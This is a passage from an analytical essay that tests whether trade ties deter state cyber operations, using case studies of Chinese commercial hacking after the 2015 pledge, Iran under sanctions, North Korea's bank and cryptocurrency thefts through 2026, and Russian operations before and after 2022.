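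On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. China had previously rejected the distinction between spying for national security and stealing for commercial gain. Nye thinks public embarrassment and the threat of sanctions probably led it to accept the distinction. The planned sanctions covered only companies and individuals that had profited from the theft, so they directly threatened only a small part of China's trade.

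The best data on whether China's conduct changed come from the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that its analysts believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Of these, 182 affected American networks and 80 affected networks elsewhere. The monthly figures below come from MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), which drew on FireEye's data.

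| Date | Event | Intrusions per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Peak of the recorded activity | Just over 70 |
| May 2014 | Indictment of five Chinese officers | |
| Mid-2014 | Steady decline begins | |
| April 2015 | Obama's order allowing sanctions | |
| Early September 2015 | Sanctions under public discussion | About 10 |
| 25 September 2015 | The pledge | |
| 31 December 2015 | China puts its military cyber forces under a new command | |

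Intrusions had already fallen by about 86 percent from their peak before the presidents reached an agreement. The dates therefore don't support Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), which reported FireEye's finding as a sign that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The sanctions order also came too late to have started the decline.

The 2014 indictment fits the timing better. It carried no economic penalty, and the officers were unlikely to stand trial, but it showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers and that the government was willing to accuse them in public. It may have raised China's estimates of p (the chance of being identified) and q (the chance of a response). FireEye thought American pressure had contributed, along with publicity and changes inside China.

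The count is also limited because FireEye could see only the networks it had access to. The count included all kinds of intrusion, although the pledge covered only commercial theft, so spying on a defence contractor did not obviously break the agreement. Still, the fall was probably real. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA both said that Chinese hacking had declined. When FireEye announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity.

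### Other explanations for the fall

Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He had begun an anti-corruption campaign in early 2013, and he wanted the armed forces to concentrate on fighting. Some of Unit 61398's thefts may have been private business. American prosecutors alleged that a Chinese state-owned company had hired the unit to build a "secret" database of corporate information. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise its military and reduce corruption. He said the end of the trade in stolen information was a big loss for some companies and military units, but not a significant one for China as a whole.

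If Lewis is right, the benefit B was small for the leaders even though it was large for the hackers. A modest threat could then have been enough, and we would learn little from the episode about whether economic ties can stop something the leadership really wants. The formal reorganisation of the military's cyber forces came only at the end of 2015, after most of the fall, so it can't explain the fall by itself. The anti-corruption campaign had started early enough to do so.

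Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. Greg Austin, who has written a book on China's cyber policy, thinks they went from taking everything they could to choosing their targets. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, imagined their superiors telling them to steal what was worth stealing but "in a way that's not so obvious". If they are right, the threat of punishment led China to lower p rather than give up theft.

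FireEye's details give some support to each explanation. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or chemicals for semiconductor production, though FireEye saw no theft of data. Another group seems to have stopped attacking American organisations after 2014, but it then broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. American pressure may have made American targets less attractive, or the group may simply have received new assignments.

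### The return of commercial theft

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (July 2018) reported that Chinese activity was continuing, but at lower volumes than before the 2015 agreement. Most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology firms whose products other companies and governments relied on. *Defense News* presented the report as a warning that the threat was expanding, which Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* called at least somewhat misleading.

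Four months later, the American government gave a more pessimistic account. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) described Chinese theft as increasing in frequency and sophistication. Jeff Sessions, the attorney general, said that China had obviously not kept its commitment, and Robert Joyce of the NSA reported a resurgence over the previous year. The trade office had an interest in reporting more theft, because it had already imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese imports and had cited theft as one of the reasons. But the two accounts are compatible, because hacking could have been rising in 2018 and still been below its 2013 peak.

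Other evidence shows that some theft never stopped. An American indictment quoted in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) alleges that hackers placed malware on the network of an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey about a month after Xi's promise, and later stole data on fire-suppression systems. In another case, announced in October 2018, prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers of directing a hacking campaign that lasted at least five years and affected 13 companies. The hackers wanted data on a jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own. Britain had a similar agreement with China, and the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* blamed the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, for a campaign that broke it.

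The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* disputes how clearly China broke its promise. It finds fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly violated the terms, and argues that the word "knowingly" in them may have encouraged the Chinese government to keep its distance from the hackers. If the government could keep the promise by not asking what the hackers were doing, the promise was a weak restraint.

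Trade between the United States and China stayed large from 2013 to 2017, while Chinese hacking fell sharply and then began to rise again. The amount of trade can't explain these changes in hacking by itself. The rise began before the first American tariffs in July 2018, so it was not simply a response to lost trade. China may have expected trade relations to get worse, which would fit Copeland's theory, but showing this would require evidence of what its leaders believed. China's operations after 2018 provide a longer test of how it responded to hesitant punishment.

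### Iran and the nuclear deal

Iran's economic ties changed more abruptly. Western governments tightened sanctions on its oil and banks in 2012. In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for broad sanctions relief, which began in January 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. If the prospect of losing trade restrains destructive operations, Iran should have been more careful during the relief than before or after it.

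The years before the deal fit this expectation. Many analysts blamed Iran for the destructive attack on Saudi Aramco in 2012 and for flooding American banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, which made their online services hard to reach. But Nye reports that some analysts saw the attacks on banks as retaliation for the Stuxnet sabotage. Sanctions reduced what Iran had to lose, but they also angered it, which may have given it a separate motive. Both effects would make attacks more likely, so the timing can't show which one mattered.

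Iran kept hacking during the sanctions relief. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center judged that Iranian operations often focused on regional rivals such as Saudi Arabia and Israel, but that Iran also targeted American networks in 2017. One group that usually concentrated on Saudi Arabia stepped up its attacks on American financial and technology companies, and others targeted American defence and aerospace firms. These operations were mostly theft of technology, and the trade argument does not imply that sanctions relief would stop such theft. The agency thought Iran stole partly because it needed growth outside the oil industry, so better access to markets might even have made some stolen designs more useful.

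Destructive attacks also continued. In November 2016, ten months after the relief began, a new version of Shamoon, the malware used against Aramco, wiped computers at several Saudi organisations. Another version hit the Italian oil services company Saipem in December 2018, seven months after the American withdrawal. Many analysts suspected Iran in both cases. The 2016 attack is harder to reconcile with the trade argument, because Iran then had newly restored oil sales to protect.

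A defender of the argument could answer that Saudi Arabia was not the source of the sanctions relief. Iran hardly traded with it, and the United States and Europe were unlikely to give up the nuclear deal over damaged Saudi computers. Iran would then have risked little by attacking Saudi Arabia, and would have held back only against states that could withdraw the relief. This reading is reasonable, though it was made after the fact. It would be stronger if Iran had clearly stopped destructive attacks on American targets because of the deal, but the bank attacks had already ended in 2013, two years before it.

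Iran's history alone can't isolate the effect of sanctions, because the sabotage of its nuclear programme, its rivalry with Saudi Arabia and its hackers' abilities changed along with the sanctions between 2012 and 2018. Destructive attacks were also so rare that a single undiscovered operation could change the pattern. At most, the Iranian case is evidence against the idea that sanctions relief makes a state generally peaceful online. It provides little evidence about whether relief made Iran more careful toward the United States.

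### The critics

Soesanto, a researcher at ETH Zürich, rejects entanglement more broadly. He argues that no example supports it in cyberspace and offers four that count against it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed close allies spying on each other. The Obama–Xi pledge collapsed. Hackers with suspected links to North Korea targeted Chinese security researchers, although North Korea's economy depends on China more than on any other country. In 2017, attackers deployed the Triton malware at Saudi Arabia's Petro Rabigh refinery.

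Three of these cases are about stealing information, and Nye does not expect entanglement to prevent much of that. The allies who spied on each other did not try to black out each other's cities. Soesanto's examples do refute a common reading of the idea, that trade makes states leave each other's networks alone.

Triton, the malware used against a Saudi refinery, is a more serious problem for the argument. Its makers designed it to disable the safety systems that prevent industrial accidents, so it could have killed people. In October 2018 FireEye concluded with high confidence that a Russian government research institute had supported the intrusion. That same month, while Western executives stayed away from a Saudi investment conference over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Russia sent a delegation of 30 top executives. Vladimir Putin asked why Russia should take any steps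 that could harm its relations with Saudi Arabia. Russia valued those relations, yet it had apparently been willing to endanger the refinery.

Russia may have expected not to be caught for the Triton attack, or expected the Saudis to overlook it, and they did keep doing business with Russia. But a defender of the trade argument could offer the same explanation for any attack, so Triton is better treated as evidence that ordinary commercial ties do not reliably prevent sabotage. It is weaker evidence against Nye's claim about China and the United States, whose economies are much more closely connected. The motive is also in some doubt. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a former American intelligence officer who worked on Russia, said that the targeting did not fit her understanding of Russia's goals.

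Soesanto's demand for a positive example is hard to meet, because a state that decides against an attack leaves nothing for investigators to find. Nye accepts that it is always difficult to show that deterrence caused restraint in a particular case. He had also already answered two common objections to entanglement. One is that interdependence did not prevent the First World War. Nye replies that the leaders of 1914 expected a short war and would probably have chosen differently if they had foreseen losing their thrones. The other is that restraint may be "self-deterrence", the political scientist Robert Jervis's term for holding back from fear of imaginary dangers. Nye replies that a state may also hold back because it has correctly calculated that an attack would hurt it. These replies make it plausible that entanglement restrains states, but they do not show that it has prevented a cyberattack.

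Brantly (2018), in *Conceptualizing Cyber Deterrence by Entanglement*, finds that threats and better defences have had limited success, and proposes a different kind of interdependence. Under "technical entanglement", states would depend on each other within cyberspace itself, which would make disrupting or degrading networks undesirable. If two countries' banks or power companies relied on the same systems, an attacker would damage its own services directly, before any loss of exports. This would make D larger and easier to predict, but it would also give a hostile state more ways into the other's systems. It would do little to stop espionage, since copying a file leaves shared systems running.

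Entanglement can also restrain the victim, as it did Japan in the rare-earths dispute. Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue* argues that the United States tolerated Chinese hacking because its government thought it would lose more by retaliating, and that its adversaries understood this. Nye describes the same problem among companies, some of which feared reprisals and found it cheaper to accept the theft of their secrets.

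By 2018 the American military was no longer relying on adversaries to restrain themselves. US Cyber Command adopted a strategy called persistent engagement, under which its hackers continuously confront adversaries on foreign networks instead of waiting for an attack. Before that year's midterm elections, the command temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert influence campaigns. According to Soesanto, the agency later rebuilt itself.

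## North Korea, a state with little trade to lose, 2009 to 2026

The United Nations Security Council first sanctioned North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and by the end of 2017 had banned most of the country's legal exports. In October 2026 North Korean hackers took more than $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, according to the FBI. Having little trade to lose explains part of this record, but it does not explain why most of North Korea's destructive operations came before the harshest sanctions, or why the country has so little to fear from China, which supplies nearly all its imports.

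### Disruption and sabotage, 2009 to 2014

North Korea's hackers attacked South Korea five years before the attack on a Hollywood company that Yeung (2026), in *How North Korea built the world's best army of hackers*, describes as their introduction to the world. In July 2009, floods of traffic blocked government, bank and news websites in South Korea and the United States. In April 2011, an attack deleted data at the South Korean bank Nonghyup, and its customers could not use cash machines or online banking for days. In March 2013, another wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. None of the three attacks made money, and South Korean officials blamed the North for all of them, though their evidence was weaker for the 2009 attack than for the later two.

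The UN Security Council tightened sanctions shortly before two of these attacks, in June 2009, a month before the websites went down, and in March 2013, less than two weeks before the computers were wiped. Anger may therefore have been a motive, as it may have been for Iran after Stuxnet, although South Korea and the United States were also holding military exercises in March 2013. The sanctions of those years mainly targeted weapons, luxury goods and particular banks and companies. They left most ordinary trade alone, and that trade was growing.

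North Korea also had income to lose from South Korea. The two countries ran a joint industrial zone at Kaesong, where southern companies employed some 50,000 northern workers. The risk of losing that income did not prevent the 2011 and 2013 attacks. In April 2013, North Korea withdrew its workers for five months in a political quarrel, so its leaders were willing to give up the income for other aims.

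In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures, the Hollywood studio, and published its emails, unreleased films and employees' personal data. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un, and the hackers threatened cinemas that showed it. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. Two weeks later, the United States sanctioned three North Korean organisations and ten individuals.

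Of these early cases, the Sony attack best fits the "nothing to lose" reading. North Korea had almost no trade with the United States, or with Japan, where Sony has its headquarters, so neither could punish it by cutting trade.

### Bank theft and ransom, 2015 to 2017

Sekoia's *Beyond Lazarus* cites two security companies' estimate that North Korea's hacking operations began to turn from espionage and sabotage into a major source of revenue around 2014. In February 2016, hackers used the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, the most famous early victim, to send payment orders for almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank stopped most of the orders, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos.

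In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and demanded a ransom. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The malware earned its makers only about $140,000 in the weeks after the attack. The United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed North Korea in December. In September 2018, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part in the WannaCry attack and the attacks on Sony and Bangladesh Bank.

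WannaCry also spread to Chinese universities and petrol stations and to Russia's interior ministry. China and Russia did the most to shield North Korea, so the attack is hard to explain if the regime cared about its remaining ties. Whoever released the malware may not have foreseen how far it would spread. No operation that governments have since publicly attributed to North Korea has caused such indiscriminate damage.

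After North Korea's nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017, the Security Council tightened sanctions, restricting and then banning the country's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. It also capped the country's oil imports and ordered other states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

### Cryptocurrency, 2017 to 2026

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold large sums that thieves can move abroad in minutes without a bank's consent, which makes them better targets than central banks. The biggest such theft before 2026 took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor.

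In September 2026, thieves robbed another exchange, Bitget. The first estimate of the loss was $351.6 million (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*), which the company raised to $387.5 million (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*). Gracy Chen, Bitget's chief executive, blamed North Korean hackers, citing internet addresses, behaviour and traces on the blockchain, the public record of transactions. Her claim, made by the victim within days of the theft, is weaker evidence than an FBI finding.

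Five weeks later, thieves emptied accounts at Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs put the loss at $6.36 billion, most of it taken in about 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor within a day, and the FBI did the same on 31 October.

The table compares these thefts with North Korea's trade. The trade figures are estimates by KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, which relies mainly on other countries' customs records and leaves out trade between the two Koreas. The theft figures come from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, except the one for 2026. That figure adds up Binance, Bitget and a theft of nearly $300 million from the company KelpDAO.

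| Year | Recorded trade, billions of dollars | China's share | Cryptocurrency thefts, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7.6 | 90% | |
| 2016 | 6.5 | 93% | |
| 2018 | 2.8 | 96% | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 0.7 | 96% | 0.4 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 97% | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 2.8 | 98% | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 98% | 1.3 |
| 2025 | | | 2.0 |
| 2026 | | | At least 7.0 |

The yearly totals are uncertain because Chainalysis first put the 2023 thefts at about $1 billion and later cut the figure by a third. A single theft can also account for most of a year's losses. In *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, Lee (2026) cites Chainalysis figures in which suspected North Korean attacks rose from 15 percent of cryptocurrency-heist losses in 2021 to nearly 89 percent in 2026. Binance accounts for most of the 2026 losses, so this rise does not mean that North Korea now carries out nine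 thefts in ten.

The US State Department also estimates the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The two estimates are not fully independent, because governments and companies trace the same public transactions and share their findings.

### Salaries under false names

North Korea also earns money from programmers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Sekoia counts thousands of these programmers. They send their salaries home, and some use their access to an employer's systems to help with other operations. In one American case, a woman in Arizona kept company laptops in her home so that the workers using them appeared to be in the United States. The workers had jobs at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. In July 2025,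 a court sentenced her to more than eight years in prison.

A UN panel of experts, which monitored the sanctions until 2024, estimated that the scheme earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. The range is wide because little is known about how many workers there are or how much of their pay the state takes. On 28 October 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians over the scheme (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). The Binance theft came the next day. The hackers must have prepared it well in advance, so it was not a response to the sanctions, but fear of more sanctions had not stopped them.

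### How much of the state's income comes from hacking

In March 2024, the UN panel published the most widely repeated estimates, which came from two unnamed member states. One said hacking brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency. The other said hacking paid for about 40 percent of the country's programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The panel did not publish the method behind either figure.

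The panel's estimate that hacking supplied half of North Korea's foreign income may have been reasonable when it was published, but it fits badly with newer figures. Lee cites an estimate that the country has earned $22 billion abroad since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. That averages more than $5 billion a year over four years, so thefts of $2 billion in 2025 would have been well under half of foreign income. Either the Russian figure includes arms, oil and technology that never became cash, or hacking's share had fallen by 2025. The Binance theft may have raised that share again in 2026.

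The size of North Korea's economy is uncertain. Lee puts the Binance theft at 22 percent of the country's 2025 gross domestic product, which implies an economy of about $29 billion. An analyst in CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea* (2026) puts the theft at about one-sixth of annual national income, which implies about $38 billion.

The weapons estimate is also hard to make because money is interchangeable. If stolen cryptocurrency pays for fuel, it frees other income for missiles. There is some direct evidence, however. NDTV's *North Korea Has Stolen Billions In Crypto, Tech Firm Salaries* reports that a monitoring team found North Korea had used cryptocurrency for military purchases. The United States and ten allies set up the team after the UN panel lost its mandate. All its members oppose North Korea's weapons programmes, and China and Russia do not take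 part. The team's claim that hackers fund the weapons is credible, but no outsider can say with confidence what share they fund.

### What fits "nothing to lose"

The thefts fit this reading well. In the calculation B > D + p × q × S, p, the chance that others identify the culprit, is now close to 1 for a large North Korean theft, yet the hackers continue. Other states have few further punishments to impose. Lee reported that President Trump said he did not yet know whether North Korea was behind the Binance theft, and that his government would raise the matter with North Korea if it was.

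North Korea does not admit to the thefts. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, accused the United States of trying to brand the country a "cyber criminal state" and complained of damage to its international image, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). The government may care a little about its reputation, but it can easily deny the thefts, which bring in billions.

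Freezing the stolen money reduces B, the gain a state expects, but perhaps by less than it seems. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that companies and officials had frozen about $3 billion of the Binance money within days. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, said that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If it took a lump sum, the launderers bear the loss from later freezes. They may then pay less for the next haul, so freezes could still discourage future thefts. Even if half of the stolen money is recovered, North Korea could keep more than the value of its entire recorded trade for 2024.

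### What North Korea could still lose

The money North Korea steals is worth little unless the country can buy things with it. By KOTRA's estimates, North Korea imported about $2 billion more than it exported in both 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of the imports came from China. It must pay for the difference somehow, and theft is one likely source. The more it steals, the more it can buy from Chinese suppliers, and the more it would lose if they stopped selling. Trade and theft therefore depend on each other here, although the "nothing to lose" reading treats them as alternatives.

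The hackers also need a working cryptocurrency market. A theft that crashed prices or shut down the services that convert coins into cash would destroy part of the loot's value. This loss is D, the harm an attacker does to itself.

There is little sign that North Korea has held back for this reason. The Binance thieves took $6.36 billion from an exchange that much of the market relies on, and it closed for several days. The exchange survived because it held enough reserves to replace about 90 percent of the stolen coins. Changpeng Zhao, its founder, credited American law enforcement with preventing a large fall in the price of Bitcoin. The hackers could not have counted on the reserves or the help from law enforcement. The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, a smaller victim, did not survive. It announced in December 2024 that it would close, months after a theft of about $300 million that the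 FBI later attributed to TraderTraitor.

Rivalry among the hackers' organisations may make such restraint less likely. Sekoia describes agencies that are constantly reorganised and compete for Kim Jong Un's favour, and finds that nearly all the groups steal, either as their main task or to pay for their own espionage and sabotage. A unit that spares an exchange to protect the market leaves the money for another unit to steal. The damage to the market also builds up slowly. Analysts told Lee that the Binance theft could make traditional companies warier of blockchain technology.

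North Korea's hackers have not tried to wreck the exchanges they rob, but thieves have no reason to. At Binance, they destroyed their own tools and traces to make the theft harder to investigate. Their restraint toward the wider financial system therefore looks more like a lack of interest in damage than a decision to protect a source of income. An attack that disabled several exchanges without taking any money would be evidence against even this limited claim.

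North Korea's remote workers have a clearer reason not to harm the companies that employ them. A programmer who sabotages an employer loses the salary, and companies that discover they have hired North Koreans check new applicants more carefully. But this incentive ends when the worker loses the job. In January 2025, the FBI warned that some workers, once discovered, had threatened to publish stolen data unless the company paid.

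### What China could do

China supplies almost everything North Korea legally imports, including most of its fuel, so it could impose a penalty that nobody else can. In 2017, in response to nuclear and missile tests, it voted for the Security Council's export bans and then largely enforced them. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018, by KOTRA's estimate. China has never publicly imposed a comparable penalty for hacking.

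It has shown little interest in doing so since. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over missile launches. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel's mandate and China abstained. When a reporter asked about Binance on 2 November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was not aware of the situation, according to the Chinese news report *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？* (孟, 2026).

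This changes how the calculation applies to North Korea. The invented outsider in the first section's table had an S of only 5 and stood to gain 10. Suppose instead that North Korea would lose 100 if China cut it off, but thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that China would respond. If p is 0.8, its expected loss is 0.8, far less than the gain of 10, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese response above 1 in 8.

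China has its own reasons to do nothing. A real cutoff could bring down the government in Pyongyang, sending refugees across the border and perhaps putting American troops next to China. Few of the victims are Chinese, partly because China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021. Suspected North Korean hackers have also targeted Chinese security researchers (see the previous section), but this did far less harm than a bank robbery would.

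China could also act without threatening North Korea's survival. Chinese intermediaries play a central role in disguising and cashing out the stolen funds, according to the monitoring team's findings reported in IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*. Sekoia also found relays for North Korean operations in China and Russia. Arresting the launderers and closing the front companies would do China little harm. North Korea would still have reason to steal, but each theft would bring in less. China has not done this on a scale that visibly slowed the thefts, so fear of a North Korean collapse cannot fully explain its inaction.

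### A lost restraint or a need for money

Sanctions could have encouraged North Korean hacking in two ways. They may have lowered S by removing a restraint, since a state that has already lost its trade cannot be deterred by the threat of losing it. Or they may have raised B by closing off legal ways to earn money, which left the state needing another source.

| What to look at | If sanctions removed a restraint | If sanctions created a need for money | What happened |
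|---|---|---|---|
| Operations after the export bans of 2016 and 2017 | More of every kind, including destruction | More theft | More theft, and no new Sony or WannaCry |
| When the thefts began | After the loss of trade | After the loss of income | Before the export bans |
| New income that does not depend on good conduct | No change | Less theft | More theft |

The first row supports the need for money as the explanation. North Korea wiped computers at South Korean banks and Sony while its trade was near its peak, then concentrated on theft after its exports collapsed. If trade had been restraining its destructive attacks, they should have increased when exports fell.

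The timing of the thefts fits neither explanation. Hackers struck Bangladesh Bank in February 2016, a month before the Security Council first restricted coal exports, and Sekoia dates North Korea's turn to hacking for revenue to about two years earlier. Earlier sanctions had already made it harder to use foreign banks, so some need for money may have come first. But North Korea had made money from counterfeit dollars, drugs and smuggled cigarettes before the UN imposed any sanctions, so its willingness to earn money through crime predates that pressure.

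The income from Russia is the strongest evidence against the explanation that North Korea steals because it needs money. A government that stole only to cover a shortage should have stolen less once billions of dollars arrived, but the thefts rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to at least $7 billion in 2026. The explanation could still be right if a state building nuclear weapons and modernising its army always needs more money. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee that North Korea had "every incentive" to continue. But if no amount of income would be enough, sanctions did not create the need and lifting them would not end it.

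Opportunity probably explains much of the growth. Cryptocurrency exchanges came to hold far more money, and the hackers became more skilled, possibly with the help of AI tools. Both changes would have raised B even if sanctions had stayed the same. Researchers have found a statistical link between export sanctions and espionage across many countries, but an average relationship for espionage cannot establish why North Korea steals money.

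Comparing two kinds of relief would better test why North Korea steals. If partners gave it money or market access without conditions, thefts should fall only if it had been stealing from need. If they offered access that they would withdraw after the next theft, and North Korea believed them, a larger fall would suggest that having little trade to lose had mattered too. North Korea's income from Russia resembles unconditional relief, but its effect on theft is hard to isolate because targets grew larger and the hackers improved over the same period. Nobody has tried making relief conditional on an end to the hacking.

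Evidence from inside the government would be more direct. Orders that set earning targets for hackers, and raised them when coal revenue fell, would suggest that the attacks were driven by a need for money. Records showing that officials had cancelled attacks for fear of losing trade, but stopped doing so after 2017, would suggest that trade had once restrained them. The destructive attacks of 2011 to 2014 make such records of cancelled attacks unlikely to exist, but a single defector with access to those decisions could change that judgement.

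## Russia before and after its exclusion from Western markets, 2007 to 2026

Russia supplied almost a third of the EU's imported fuel in 2013 and far less by 2025. Most of that trade ended because Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so comparing Russia's conduct before and after the invasion is a test of whether trade had restrained it. While the trade was still large, Russian hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine, interfered in an American election and released the most damaging malware on record. Sabotage in Europe has increased since 2022, but the war is a better explanation than the loss of trade.

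### What Russia had to lose

Russia's trade in goods was worth 44 percent of its output in 2007 and 38 percent in 2013, according to IndexMundi's *Russia*. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States and the EU limited lending to its big banks and oil companies and blocked sales of some drilling equipment to Russia, but the EU kept buying Russian fuel. Goods trade was worth 43 percent of output in 2021, according to World Bank figures, which was higher than in 2013.

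| Measure | Before 2014 | 2014 to 2021 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade as a share of Russia's output | 44% (2007), 38% (2013) | 37% (2016), 43% (2021) | 35% (2025) |
| Russia's share of the EU's fuel imports | 32% of all fuel (2013) | 29% of oil, 45% of pipeline gas (2021) | 1% of oil, 10% to 16% of pipeline gas (2025) |
| Central bank reserves | Mostly dollars and euros | More gold and yuan, fewer dollars | About $300 billion frozen |

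The 2013 fuel figure comes from Trading Economics and the later ones from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Eurostat has published two different figures for Russia's share of EU pipeline gas imports in 2025. *EU trade with Russia* (2026) gives 16 percent, and *EU imports of energy products decreased again in 2025* (2026), published a month later, gives 10.4 percent.

EU imports from Russia fell by 90 percent between early 2022 and late 2025, but Russia found other partners. According to the World Bank, its goods imports fell from 16.5 percent of output in 2021 to 12 percent in 2022, then recovered to about 16 percent by 2024. Its exports fell from 27 to 19 percent of output and stayed down. Russia was sensitive to the loss of Western suppliers but not very vulnerable to it. It is shut out of Western markets but is not an outsider in the way North Korea is.

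Changes in the central bank's reserves are a clue to what Russian officials expected. After 2014 the bank raised gold from 8 to 21 percent of its reserves and yuan from nothing to 17 percent, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin’s gold* (2023). In 2018 it converted a substantial part of its dollars into yuan, according to BOFIT (2022), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. During 2021 it cut dollars from 21 to 11 percent but raised euros from 29 to 34 percent, BNN Bloomberg reported.

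Russia's central bank seems to have prepared for American sanctions but not European ones. It held around $207 billion in euros at the start of 2022, according to The Fiji Times' *What and where are Russia's $300 billion in reserves*. Two months later, Western governments froze about half of its reserves. The bank's managers may not have known that an invasion was coming, so their choices are better evidence of how they expected Europe to respond to Russia's usual conduct, including its hacking, than to a war.

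### Attacks by a well-connected state

In April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Floods of traffic then blocked Estonian government, bank and news websites on and off for about three weeks. Russia denied involvement and refused to help Estonia's investigators, and nobody has proved that the Russian state ordered the attacks. That spring Russia also used trade to punish its smaller neighbour by cutting rail shipments of oil through Estonian ports, though it blamed track repairs.

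In December 2015, hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine by taking over the computers of regional power companies and opening circuit breakers remotely. A year later they cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. Russia was already fighting in eastern Ukraine, so these attacks are poor evidence of how it treats a trading partner in peacetime.

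Russia's interference in the 2016 American election is better evidence. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, stole and leaked Democratic Party emails, while staff of the Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media. The United States and Russia were at peace, although they traded little with each other.

In an espionage operation discovered in December 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in software updates from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then spied on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies without damaging their systems. Russian spying has continued at every level of trade with the West. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports French findings that the FSB, Russia's security service, broke into French ministry systems in 2014, the French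 embassy's network in Moscow in 2018 and a defence research institute in 2025.

Russia also used violence inside NATO countries during these years. In October 2014 an explosion at an arms depot in the Czech village of Vrbětice killed two people, and the Czech government later blamed GRU officers. In March 2018 GRU officers used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman later died from the same agent. Russia was therefore willing to carry out deadly operations in Europe before it lost its trade there.

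### What the attacks cost Russia before 2022

| Operation | Penalty | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | None against Russia. Estonia fined one student | |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016 | EU sanctions on a GRU unit | July 2020 |
| American election, 2016 | The United States expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two compounds and sanctioned the GRU and the FSB | December 2016 |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | Joint accusation, then American sanctions on 5 organisations and 19 people, partly for election interference | February and March 2018 |
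| SolarWinds, 2020 | The United States expelled 10 officials, sanctioned six technology companies and barred its banks from buying newly issued Russian government bonds | April 2021 |

None of these penalties applied to Russia's sales of oil, gas or metals. The bond ban was the most economically substantial, but it still let American investors buy the same bonds from other holders.

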